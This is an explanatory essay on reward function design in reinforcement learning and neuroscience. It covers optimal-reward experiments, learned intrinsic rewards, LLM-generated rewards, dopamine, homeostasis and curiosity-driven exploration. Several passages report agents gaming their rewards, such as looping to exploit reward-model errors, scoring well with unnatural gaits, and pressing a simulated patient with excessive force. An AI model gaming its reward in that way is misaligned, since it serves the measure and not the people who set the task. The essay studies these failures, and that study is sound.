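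The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function whose learner achieves the highest fitness on average:

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

The search runs over a set of candidate reward functions r. The history h is the whole lifetime of an agent that learns from r in a randomly drawn environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime. The simplest way to solve the problem is to let new agents live out their lives with each candidate in many environments, then compare the agents' average fitness across candidates.

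One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which depends only on whether the agent has just eaten. The winner can't be worse than this reward, because the search includes it. The experiments tested whether a different reward could be better.

Only the reward function carries over from one lifetime to the next. Each new agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and has to learn its own value estimates. A good reward function can therefore capture only what is the same in every environment, and the agent has to learn what is specific to its own.

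### Two boxes and a late supply of food

The first experiment takes place on a 6×6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Two of the grid's four corners each contain a box. The boxes' positions stay fixed during a lifetime but vary between lifetimes, which gives six possible environments. The agent can move in four directions, open a box or eat.

A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, then it opens fully and the food escapes. The agent must therefore eat immediately after opening the box. Eating adds 1 to its fitness and leaves it satiated for one step, and then it is hungry again. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step.

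The agent uses Q-learning with a table of estimates and a discount factor of 0.99. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned numbers to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes, ignoring the agent's location. They tuned the learning rate and exploration rate separately for each function so that the comparison would be fair to the fitness-based rewards.

In the "constant" condition, an agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always had food. In the "step" condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food in the first half. The table shows the best reward function in each condition and the best purely fitness-based one.

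| Agent and boxes | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
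| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward function gives a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. This reward and the reward for eating are both higher if the other box is already open, which encourages the agent to move back and forth between the boxes. This works well because an open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the trip to the other box usually takes fewer. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

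The step condition shows more clearly why a reward for opening boxes helps. During the first half of life, the fitness-based reward is −0.01 on every step, so the agent has no reason to learn the way to the boxes. When food appears, the agent has to discover by chance that it should walk to a box, open it and eat at once. With the best reward function, opening a box brings −0.01 and everything else brings −0.05. So the agent spends the first half of its life learning to reach and open the boxes in its particular environment, and when the food arrives it only has to learn to eat.

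The small negative rewards for hunger also encourage the agent to explore. Its estimates of each action's value start near 0, so an action that doesn't lead to food soon looks worse than one it hasn't tried. Fitness-based rewards that gave exactly 0 for hunger did much worse. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which policy is best in an endless task, but it changed how quickly these agents learned.

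Agents trained on some of the other reward functions kept both boxes open even longer than agents trained on the best one, but they ate less because they didn't take the time to eat after opening a box. Rewarding a useful intermediate step can thus lead an agent to neglect the purpose of that step, as happened with the targets in CoastRunners.

### A worm the agent can't see

In the second experiment, the reward depends on a record the agent keeps of its own actions. The 3×3 grid consists of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches one, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal.

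This agent builds a model of its environment from experience and plans the best route according to that model. The model is based on the false assumption that the current observation contains everything relevant, so it predicts worms where the agent found them before.

The reward had one part for eating and another for taking an action that the agent hadn't recently taken in the same place. If the agent last took the action there c steps ago, the second part was 1 − 1/c, which is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.9 after ten. The search set the weight of each part.

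| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck and ate far less than one that moved at random. The best reward made the agent search the corridors systematically for its whole life.

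Potential-based shaping couldn't have achieved this, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the agent got stuck by following the policy that looked best under its faulty model. Singh and colleagues also cite a proof that shaping has the same effect as giving a Q-learning agent different initial estimates. Experience eventually overwrites those estimates, so the effect of a shaping reward for opening boxes might have faded before the food arrived.

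These results are the basis for their view that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum. Eating increases fitness directly, opening a box does so one step later, and checking a neglected corridor may lead to a worm. The reward function assigns a number to each without dividing them into two kinds. In nature, even the clearest extrinsic rewards are indirect. Sex is more closely connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only make it more likely.

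The experiments show that selection can favour rewards for play and exploration, but not that evolution would produce such rewards from scratch. The experimenters included the term for neglected actions because they expected it to help, so the search only had to find its weight.

### When the designer and the agent should want different things

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis applied the same idea to engineering. Designers usually give an agent their own goal as its reward. Sorg and colleagues argue that a different reward can serve the designer better if the agent has limits, such as a short planning horizon or an inaccurate model.

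A later experiment used the same three corridors, but this time the agent could see the worm and planned a fixed number of steps ahead. The worm could be up to eight steps away. An agent that plans only three steps ahead can't connect its next move with a worm that far away, so every direction looks equally good and it wanders at random. Adding a reward for neglected actions makes the agent search systematically until it is close enough to plan a route to the worm.

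This extra reward made no difference to an agent that didn't plan at all, or to one that planned eight or more steps ahead and already behaved optimally. It helped agents between these extremes a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never benefit from a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

In another test, the shortest route led through a dark room in which the agent couldn't tell two positions apart. With a reward only for eating, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting to come out on the other, and ate 0.014 worms per step. The best reward included a penalty for going where the agent's model made poor predictions. With this reward, the agent took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoided the room. The same reward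 also worked well in a different environment, where a strong fan blocked the direct route.

A reward that makes up for an agent's weakness may become harmful once the weakness is gone. Suppose a designer takes the best reward from the experiment with hidden worms and gives it to an agent that can see the worms and plan perfectly. This agent could eat about once every six or seven steps, but with a weight of 0.147, eating would add only about 0.02 per step to its reward, while neglected actions can add almost 1. The agent would probably make long detours to avoid repeating itself, even if it ate less as a result. So a designer who improves the learner needs to check the reward again.

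### Learning the reward function

Trying every candidate is feasible when a reward function consists of seven numbers, but not when it is a neural network. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced exhaustive search with small adjustments to the reward during the agent's lifetime. The method worked for agents that plan with a model.

Zheng, Oh and Singh, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018), extended the approach to agents that learn a policy. Their agent contains two networks, one for the policy and one that outputs an intrinsic reward. Training alternates between two steps:

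- The policy network updates to increase the sum of the game's reward and the weighted intrinsic reward.
- The reward network updates to increase the game's reward alone. The algorithm uses the chain rule from calculus to work out how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have altered the policy update, and how that would have affected the game's reward.

For example, if a bonus for moving left makes the policy move left more often, the bonus grows when this improves the score and shrinks when it makes the score worse.

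The agent therefore changes its own reward function as it learns, unlike the agents in the experiments with boxes and worms. But it can't give itself the maximum intrinsic reward for everything, because the reward network learns only from the game's reward, which the agent can't change.

The method beat an ordinary policy-gradient agent on all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10 per cent on nine of them. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the researchers reported its best settings for each game and left the ordinary agent at its defaults. On five simulated robots that received the task reward only every 20 steps, the method improved performance on four and reduced it on the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. When the policy received only the intrinsic reward, it did about as well as with both rewards on three robots, better on one and worse on one, so the reward network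 had evidently captured much of the task.

A reward network can also learn over many lifetimes, as in the original optimal reward problem. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, gave the network the agent's full history so far and trained it to maximise the task reward over the agent's whole lifetime. In one environment, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 attempts. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward going straight back to it. Standard curiosity bonuses kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal.

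In another environment, two objects swapped their rewards every 250 attempts. A few attempts before each swap, the network began giving negative rewards for the object the agent currently preferred. This made the policy more random, so the agent adapted faster to the swap.

The learned reward transferred well to agents with different controls because it depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there. It still worked after the researchers reversed the directions of movement, added diagonal moves or replaced the learning algorithm with Q-learning. Methods that passed on a trained policy did badly when the directions changed. When nothing changed, however, one such method, RL², gave better results than the learned reward, since the agent didn't have to start from scratch.

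### Reward functions written by language models

Language models made it practical to search over reward functions written as computer code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, adopted the definition of reward design from Singh and colleagues and used GPT-4 to propose the candidates. Eureka works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward function, and writes 16 reward functions.
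2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. A separate measure of success, which serves as the fitness, scores the policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a summary of how each of its parts changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Five independent searches of five rounds each produce 400 candidates per task, far fewer than the 54,000 in the boxes experiment. Eureka's rewards did at least as well as rewards written by experts on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. Leaving out the summary in the last step lowered the average score on one group of tasks by 28.6 per cent. A few of Eureka's rewards were negatively correlated with the experts' rewards but worked much better.

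Eureka selected its rewards using the same measure used to judge the comparison, but the human experts had not necessarily optimised for it. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) identifies the underlying limitation that Eureka can refine a reward but can't determine what counts as good performance.

Many successors search differently. *R²E* (2026) assigns different roles to copies of the language model instead of asking each for the same kind of proposal. It also describes RF-Agent, which explores a tree of possible revisions.

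*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested whether such additions help, by rebuilding the methods in a common framework and giving them equal training budgets. Among six published methods, one called REvolve was the strongest overall, and most of the others performed about equally well. Of 30 individual design choices, only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that scored highest on its own reward during training;
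- summarising the feedback for the language model;
- ranking candidates by success at the task;
- showing the language model the last four turns of its history.

The researchers then combined several simple choices into two new methods, which came first and second across 21 tasks. ERA-S ranks candidates by the benchmark's own score. ERA-U has no access to that score and relies on a model that uses images of the robot to rate how well it completed the task.

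Policies with high scores didn't always behave well. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple arm movements, but at only 0.36 for patient-care tasks and 0.26 for humanoid tasks. Nine humanoid policies earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward for tasks such as walking and crawling, but the raters found all nine unnatural. A hand-written program that made the robot hop while facing backwards scored about as well. Another policy scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch, even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

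The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only two raters, both of them authors, but a force like that is clearly unacceptable no matter who rates it. The fitness measure here was the benchmark's score, which didn't penalise the force enough. The same benchmark had a separate score meant to represent the patient's preferences, and the policy did poorly on it.

People can supply some of what the measure leaves out. Ma and colleagues had a person describe in words what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 used the description to revise the reward. The resulting humanoid ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of 20 volunteers preferred its gait to the one produced by Eureka's best automatic reward. Handing this job to another model is harder. The model judge in the 2026 study rated some recordings in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and nobody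 noticed until people looked at the recordings.

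## Animals and people, whose rewards arise in the brain

The experimenters' search for good foragers did what evolution does for real animals. An animal's own nervous system produces all its reward signals, but the part of the brain that learns did not create the rule that determines them and can change it only to a limited extent.

Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, explains that the nervous system has to produce the reward signal itself because no sense organ has receptors for reward in the way that eyes have receptors for light. A dog's senses detect the smell, taste and texture of a sausage, and its brain has to work out what the sausage is worth.

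Neuroscientists use the word "reward" differently from computer scientists. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, quotes Schultz's definition of rewards as "objects or events that make us come back for more". Neurons produce reward signals in response to these objects or events. The r in the equations of reinforcement learning corresponds to the signal rather than to an object such as the piece of fruit in Singh and colleagues' account.

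### Dopamine and the missing juice

The best-known evidence that brains learn somewhat like these algorithms comes from midbrain neurons that release dopamine. Researchers had long linked these neurons to reward. For example, rats will press a bar to stimulate dopamine pathways electrically, and often prefer this to food and sex.

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared recordings from single neurons in monkeys with an algorithm from machine learning. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a little juice. Most of the dopamine neurons changed their behaviour as the monkey learned:

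- Before training, they fired a short burst just after the juice arrived.
- After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice.
- If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

This pattern matches the temporal-difference error, which is close to the term in brackets in the Q-learning rule:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

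Suppose the juice has a reward value of 1 and γ is 1. Before training, every prediction is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error when it comes on is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The error is then 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 if the juice arrives and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 if it doesn't. The response to the light persists because the monkey cannot predict when the light will come on.

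The formula also explains a puzzling effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light means food, experimenters play a sound with the light and still deliver the food, but the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

In this model, dopamine is the error in predicting reward, and r is one of the inputs used to calculate that error. Popular accounts often treat dopamine as the brain's reward, but a trained monkey still wants the juice even though the juice no longer causes a dopamine burst. The model also takes r as given, so it doesn't explain how the brain decides that juice is good.

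Later work supports the basic pattern but suggests that it doesn't account for all dopamine activity. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, a 2024 study, examined 44 reward-responsive dopamine neurons in normal rats. As a group, they fired more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected one was missing. Individually, only 13 changed significantly after an unexpected reward, and only 7 when an expected one was missing. In *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, Schultz (2019) still regards prediction error as a central dopamine signal, but describes others related to movement, motivation and the physical strength of a stimulus. Together, these signals "seem to defy a simple unifying concept".

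### Reward as a return to balance

For bodily needs, Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula for r. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to a set point. Keramati and Gutkin define an animal's drive D as the distance between its current state and the set point, and the reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance:

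r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the set point for some measure of energy is 100 and a meal adds 15. An animal at 80 is 20 below the set point before the meal and 5 below it afterwards, so the reward is 20 − 5 = +15. An animal at 98 starts 2 below and ends up 13 above, so its reward for the same meal is 2 − 13 = −11.

In this simple version, an animal at 70 would also get +15, the same as the animal at 80, but real animals find food more rewarding the hungrier they are. Keramati and Gutkin therefore prefer a drive that grows faster than the distance. If the drive is the square of the distance, the meal is worth 20² − 5² = 375 at level 80 and 30² − 15² = 675 at level 70. When there are several needs, their general formula can also make food less rewarding to a very thirsty animal.

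The battery-watching robot received a penalty on every step for being below its set point, while this animal is rewarded for the change. The two turn out to be closely related. If Dₜ is the drive at step t, the discounted sum of the animal's rewards is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change its starting point D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later distances small. Keramati and Gutkin prove the same equivalence in continuous time, and it offers a reason for animals to discount future rewards. Suppose an animal at 80 can either go straight to 100, for a reward of 20, or drop to 60 and then rise to 100, for −20 and then +40. Without discounting, both routes add up to 20, so the animal has no reason to avoid the detour, even a dangerous one. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth only −20 + 0.9 × 40 = 16.

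An animal that learns from this reward can act before a deviation happens, whereas a thermostat reacts only afterwards. In an older experiment, researchers presented animals with a distinctive cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this result with a simulated agent that could choose whether to start warming up when the cue appeared. They also predict that animals can learn deliberate precautions, such as pressing a lever for warmth when they get a signal that cold is coming.

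The theory assumes that the brain estimates a meal's benefit to the body from taste and texture, because digestion is too slow to provide this information during the meal. Very tasty food can then lead to overeating because the estimate is too high. This resembles reward hacking, except that the exploited function is a product of evolution and is located in the animal's own brain.

Researchers have since extended homeostatic reinforcement theory. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses it to explain why dopamine responses to salt depend on both the taste of salt and the body's need for it. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) combines the theory with neural networks to study eating over longer periods.

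### Do brains do reinforcement learning?

Some neuroscientists reject the label. Byrnes reports a disagreement with one of them, Eli Sennesh, who objects that it suggests reward is something in the environment, when the brain builds it from internal signals. Sennesh also objects to the implication that the brain maximises a sum of future rewards with exponential discounting, which shrinks a reward by the same factor for each further step of delay.

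The first objection is mostly about words, since Singh and colleagues had already moved the source of reward inside the animal without changing the mathematics. The second is about what brains do. Part of it would leave Keramati and Gutkin's result intact, because they say the result also holds for other forms of discounting. But the result would no longer hold if animals turned out not to maximise anything like a discounted sum.

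Byrnes replies that AI researchers would call the brain's algorithm reinforcement learning if they found it in a code repository, and that psychologists used the term long before computer scientists did. But psychologists use it very broadly. The biologist Adrian Horridge found that even headless cockroaches could learn to hold up a leg to avoid a shock. If that counts as reinforcement learning, saying that human brains do it too is safe but not very informative.

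### A part that learns and a part that steers

Food and warmth are fairly simple rewards because the body can measure what it needs. People also find it rewarding to impress a colleague or pay off a debt, and no gene can contain a description of either. *Two subsystems*, an essay Byrnes last revised in January 2026, starts by dividing the brain in a way that makes this problem easier to see.

The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Byrnes compares it to a neural network that starts with random settings, because its outputs are useless at first and it acquires all its knowledge during the animal's life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains evolved rules encoded in the genome. Some of these trigger reflexes directly. Mice, for example, apparently have a circuit that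 detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a bird, and makes them run. Other rules determine the rewards sent to the Learning Subsystem, which is how similar cortexes learn to bury nuts in squirrels and to seek status in humans.

Each subsystem needs its own visual processing. The cortex may well learn to recognise birds, but the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will do so, and therefore can't connect them to an escape reflex. The Steering Subsystem instead relies on cruder visual circuits that work without learning.

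This explains the mouse's reflex but not the debt. Byrnes proposes that parts of the Learning Subsystem learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do, and that these predictions can themselves set off its reactions. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of someone who has just seen a large spider. Knowing that the spider is still there is enough to keep the unpleasant feeling going, even after they close their eyes, because a learned predictor connects the thought of a spider with the innate reaction. If the innate circuit reacted only to visible spiders, closing one's eyes would end the feeling, and people would learn to do that.

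On this account, the innate rule stays the same, but learning still affects the reward because some of the rule's inputs come from predictors that learn throughout life.

Evidence for the general division is easier to find than evidence for the details. A 2023 study, cited in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had packed many specialised rules into those areas, although a region can have many cell types for other reasons. According to the same essay, fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's main learning centre. That fits poorly with a single reward for the whole brain.

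### The songbird's two rewards

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, a reply to the 2021 paper by Silver and colleagues, Byrnes uses a songbird to explain why a brain might need several training signals. A young bird has to learn to sing well and also decide how to divide its time between practising and looking for food. If the reward for singing increased with the quality of the song, a bird that sang badly would get little reward from practising, although it needs the practice most.

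Suppose the quality of the song is a number q between 0 and 1, and looking for food is worth 0.5. A beginner with q = 0.2 gets 0.2 for singing, so it gives up and looks for food. If the reward is 1 − q instead, the beginner gets 0.8 and keeps practising, but it learns to sing worse. Rewarding improvement also fails, because a slow learner would get almost nothing.

The solution is to send different signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the voice gets q, and the part that decides how to spend the time gets 1 − q. According to Byrnes, who cites 2011 work by Michale Fee and Jesse Goldberg, real birds evolved this solution.

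A bird learning to sing does better with a reward that makes up for its limits, as did the foragers that could plan only three steps ahead. In principle, a single reward could be enough for a bird that looked far enough ahead, since practice leads to better songs later. But a beginner has never experienced that benefit and would have to predict it weeks in advance.

Byrnes treats the bird's judgement of its own song as innate. The Asterisk essay describes a young bird memorising an older tutor's song, after which its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note it sings matches the tutor's. The corrections stop when the bird sings to a potential mate. The standard that determines the reward is therefore partly learned, and whether the bird applies it depends on who is listening.

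Some parts of a brain shouldn't learn from the main reward at all. Byrnes imagines a man, Ned, who goes camping, hears a scuttling noise, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. If the bad experience changed every connection that contributed to it, Ned would become less keen on camping, which is reasonable, but also less likely to open his eyes at such noises and less able to recognise spiders. So perception has to learn from whether its predictions come true, not from whether the outcome is pleasant. The circuits that compute the reward need even more protection, because if they were trained to maximise their own output, they could just raise it.

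### Compassion as a product of reward

Many people care about others even when they have nothing to gain. In a thought experiment by Byrnes, a supernatural being offers to give a person's spouse a small bubble tea if the person agrees to the destruction of a distant planet with billions of peaceful inhabitants. Most of us would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. Byrnes thinks human social instincts seem to show that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless.

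It is a good argument against the view that learning from reward always produces selfishness. But it shows only what a human reward function, a human brain and a human upbringing can produce together. The same combination also produces cruelty, and in some people very little concern for anyone.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* sets out Byrnes's hypothesis about how the reward function does this. The Steering Subsystem can't understand that a friend has lost her job, so it needs a simpler clue to how she feels:

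1. Innate circuits detect a face, a voice or eye contact and activate a signal that means, roughly, "thinking of another person".
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations, so any feeling the cortex now represents is likely to be the other person's.
3. A predictor that learned from one's own pleasure and displeasure responds to that feeling.
4. The Steering Subsystem converts the response into a reward. For a friend, pleasure counts as good and displeasure as bad, while for an enemy the signs are reversed. The reward is larger if the encounter seems important.

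The same circuit would therefore produce both compassion and spite. Byrnes argues that it would also make people want to be liked. Eye contact activates it strongly, and someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you, so you learn to want people to feel pleasure when they think of you.

Such a reward depends on a person's thoughts as well as their visible behavior, so it isn't "behaviorist" in Byrnes's sense. This matters for the argument about penalties and detection, because someone who hurts a friend would feel bad about it even if nobody found out.

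The mechanism lacks direct support. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, but calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". Rats will free a trapped companion if they are on friendly terms with it, but Byrnes acknowledges that a simpler reward, such as one for hearing happy squeaks, might explain this. The Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic, describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". It cites studies that found circuits for loneliness and mating in the mouse hypothalamus. These findings make it more plausible that social rewards originate there, but they don't test the four steps. The essay also warns that without a better map of the brain, researchers testing the theory would have to search without knowing quite where to look. The latest version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a preprint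 from May 2026, still presents the answer as a sketch.

### When the caregiver leaves

Innate circuits can't fully explain what people value, since people in different cultures learn to value very different things. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) suggests that children learn many of their values from the praise and disapproval of the people who raise them. An agent that learns from a reward will normally stop doing what earned it if the reward disappears, which raises the question of why these values last.

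The simulation uses a 5×5 grid with three obstacles and a green square, all in random positions. The agent can turn or move forward. Each move forward carries a penalty of 0.045, and a caregiver gives the agent a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square. After 6,000 episodes of 20 steps each, the caregiver leaves.

An ordinary agent trained with PPO soon stops going to the green square, which is correct behaviour for a reward maximiser. A route with four forward moves used to earn 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 before discounting. Without the caregiver it earns −0.18, while turning on the spot has no penalty.

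The second agent has an extra network, the internalised social reward model. While the caregiver is present, this network learns to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each state. Once the caregiver has gone, its prediction replaces the missing reward:

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Rₑ is the reward from the environment, which here is only a penalty for moving. Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, Rᵢ is the network's imitation of it, and P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this addition, the agent kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

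The extra network (the internal model) learns from the same rewards as a value function but responds differently when they stop. A value function predicts future reward, so it falls. The internal model learns only from the caregiver's feedback, so when the caregiver is absent, it doesn't learn that the green square has become worthless.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also trained agents with one obstacle and then left them alone in grids with five. Agents that kept learning from their internal reward did significantly better than agents that stopped learning when the caregiver left. The agents that kept learning did not differ significantly from agents that still received the caregiver's real reward, but ten runs per condition may have been too few to detect a small difference. An internal reward can adapt to new surroundings more easily than a policy because it only has to score one step at a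 time, while a policy has to get a whole sequence of steps right.

The method fails if the caregiver leaves too early. When the internal reward model had only a twelfth of the usual training data, the agent's internal reward rose while the number of green squares it reached fell, because it was walking in loops that exploited errors in the model. More feedback reduces these errors but takes up the caregiver's time and delays the learner's independence. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner therefore suggest that a learner is ready to leave when the benefit of one more piece of feedback no longer justifies the added time and delay.

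This reward differs from an innate drive on two of the four questions. The caregiver chose what to reward, and the agent's learning built the function that now computes the reward. As Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out, this resembles training language models on human ratings, except that here the reward model belongs to the agent. The simulation still assumes that the agent innately finds the caregiver's approval rewarding. It shows that internalisation can work in a small artificial world but does not test whether children learn this way.

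In a final experiment, a boulder blocked a second agent's path to the green square. The caregiver rewarded the first agent whenever the second one reached the square, so the first agent learned to move the boulder. It kept helping in new grids after the caregiver left, while an agent without the internal model stopped.

The caregiver in this experiment rewarded the result. A human parent would probably praise the helper as soon as the boulder was out of the way, because the helper's work is then done. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that their agent would misunderstand such praise and learn that moving boulders is the goal. It would presumably keep moving them when left alone, even if nobody needed to get past.

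## Agents rewarded by their own predictions

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent learned its internal reward from a caregiver. An agent can also generate a reward without a teacher, by predicting what will happen next and comparing the prediction with what does happen. An agent rewarded for large errors will learn to look for surprises, while one rewarded for accurate predictions will learn to look for situations it can predict. Researchers have built both kinds of agent, and they can get stuck in different ways.

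### Curiosity as a reward for being wrong

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving an agent a network that predicts the next observation and rewarding the agent by the size of the network's error. In a familiar room the error is small, so the agent gets more reward by going somewhere new. As the network learns about the new place, the error shrinks there too, and the agent moves on.

With camera images, the simplest version of this works badly. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can never predict where each leaf will be, so its error stays high and it goes on watching something that makes no difference to it. Their agent therefore predicts only those features of the image that are connected with its own actions. It uses two networks:

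1. An inverse model compares two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training it produces a compact description φ(s) of each image. Moving leaves don't help with the guess, so the description tends to leave them out.
2. A forward model takes the current description and the action and predicts the next description.

The reward is the squared distance between the predicted description and the actual one, times a constant η that sets its scale:

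r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

An engineer chose this formula, but the agent's learning keeps changing the reward. As the forward model gets better at predicting an event, the reward for that event shrinks.

Pathak and colleagues tested the agent in a maze of nine rooms from the shooting game Doom, where the only reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the shortest route to the vest was 270 steps, the curious agent reached it every time, while an ordinary agent never learned to. From 350 steps away, the curious agent still learned the task perfectly in two thirds of its runs. It also coped when white noise covered 40 per cent of its view, though the noise badly hurt a version that predicted raw pixels.

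They also ran a placebo test, replacing the curiosity reward with random numbers from several distributions. None of those agents reached the vest. Random rewards did improve Qwen's mathematics, but Qwen could already solve many of the problems. An agent that has to make a long series of good moves before its first success needs an informative reward.

With no reward from the game, the same kind of agent got through more than 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to a part of the level it could already predict. It got stuck at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. It fell in every time, so it never saw anything beyond the pit that might have rewarded it for crossing.

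*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested curious agents, which are rewarded for errors in their own predictions, in 54 environments with the external reward removed. Of these, 48 were Atari games. The study also hid the signal that an episode had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent that only tries to stay alive will get a high score. Even so, the curious agents outscored random play in about three quarters of the Atari games. In Breakout, each brick destroyed makes the pattern harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the program running the game.

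Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents often score well mainly because of how games are designed. Designers place new things along the way to the goal to keep people playing, so an agent that looks for new things often scores points as well. But in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play. The same results may therefore not hold in environments that nobody designed to be interesting.

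### Predicting a random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons a prediction can be wrong. The first, that the network has seen too few similar examples, is the only one that is a sign of novelty. The others are that the outcome is random, that the network lacks information or is too simple, and that training has failed to find a good solution.

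They therefore had the network predict the output of a second network, which has random weights that never change and turns each image into a list of numbers. The numbers have no meaning, but the image completely determines them and the first network is large enough to reproduce them, which removes the second and third sources of error. The first network predicts well on images like those it has often trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error can serve as a bonus for novelty.

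The table compares the average scores of three PPO agents on six Atari games in which rewards are rare. The second agent adds a bonus for failing to predict the next observation, and the third adds the bonus from the random network.

| Game | PPO alone | Next-observation bonus | Random-network bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
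| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Montezuma's Revenge, in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in a dangerous pyramid, had long been a standard example of a game that reinforcement learning couldn't handle. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. But most of the experiments ran for almost 2 billion frames of practice, about ten times as many as a full run of Rainbow.

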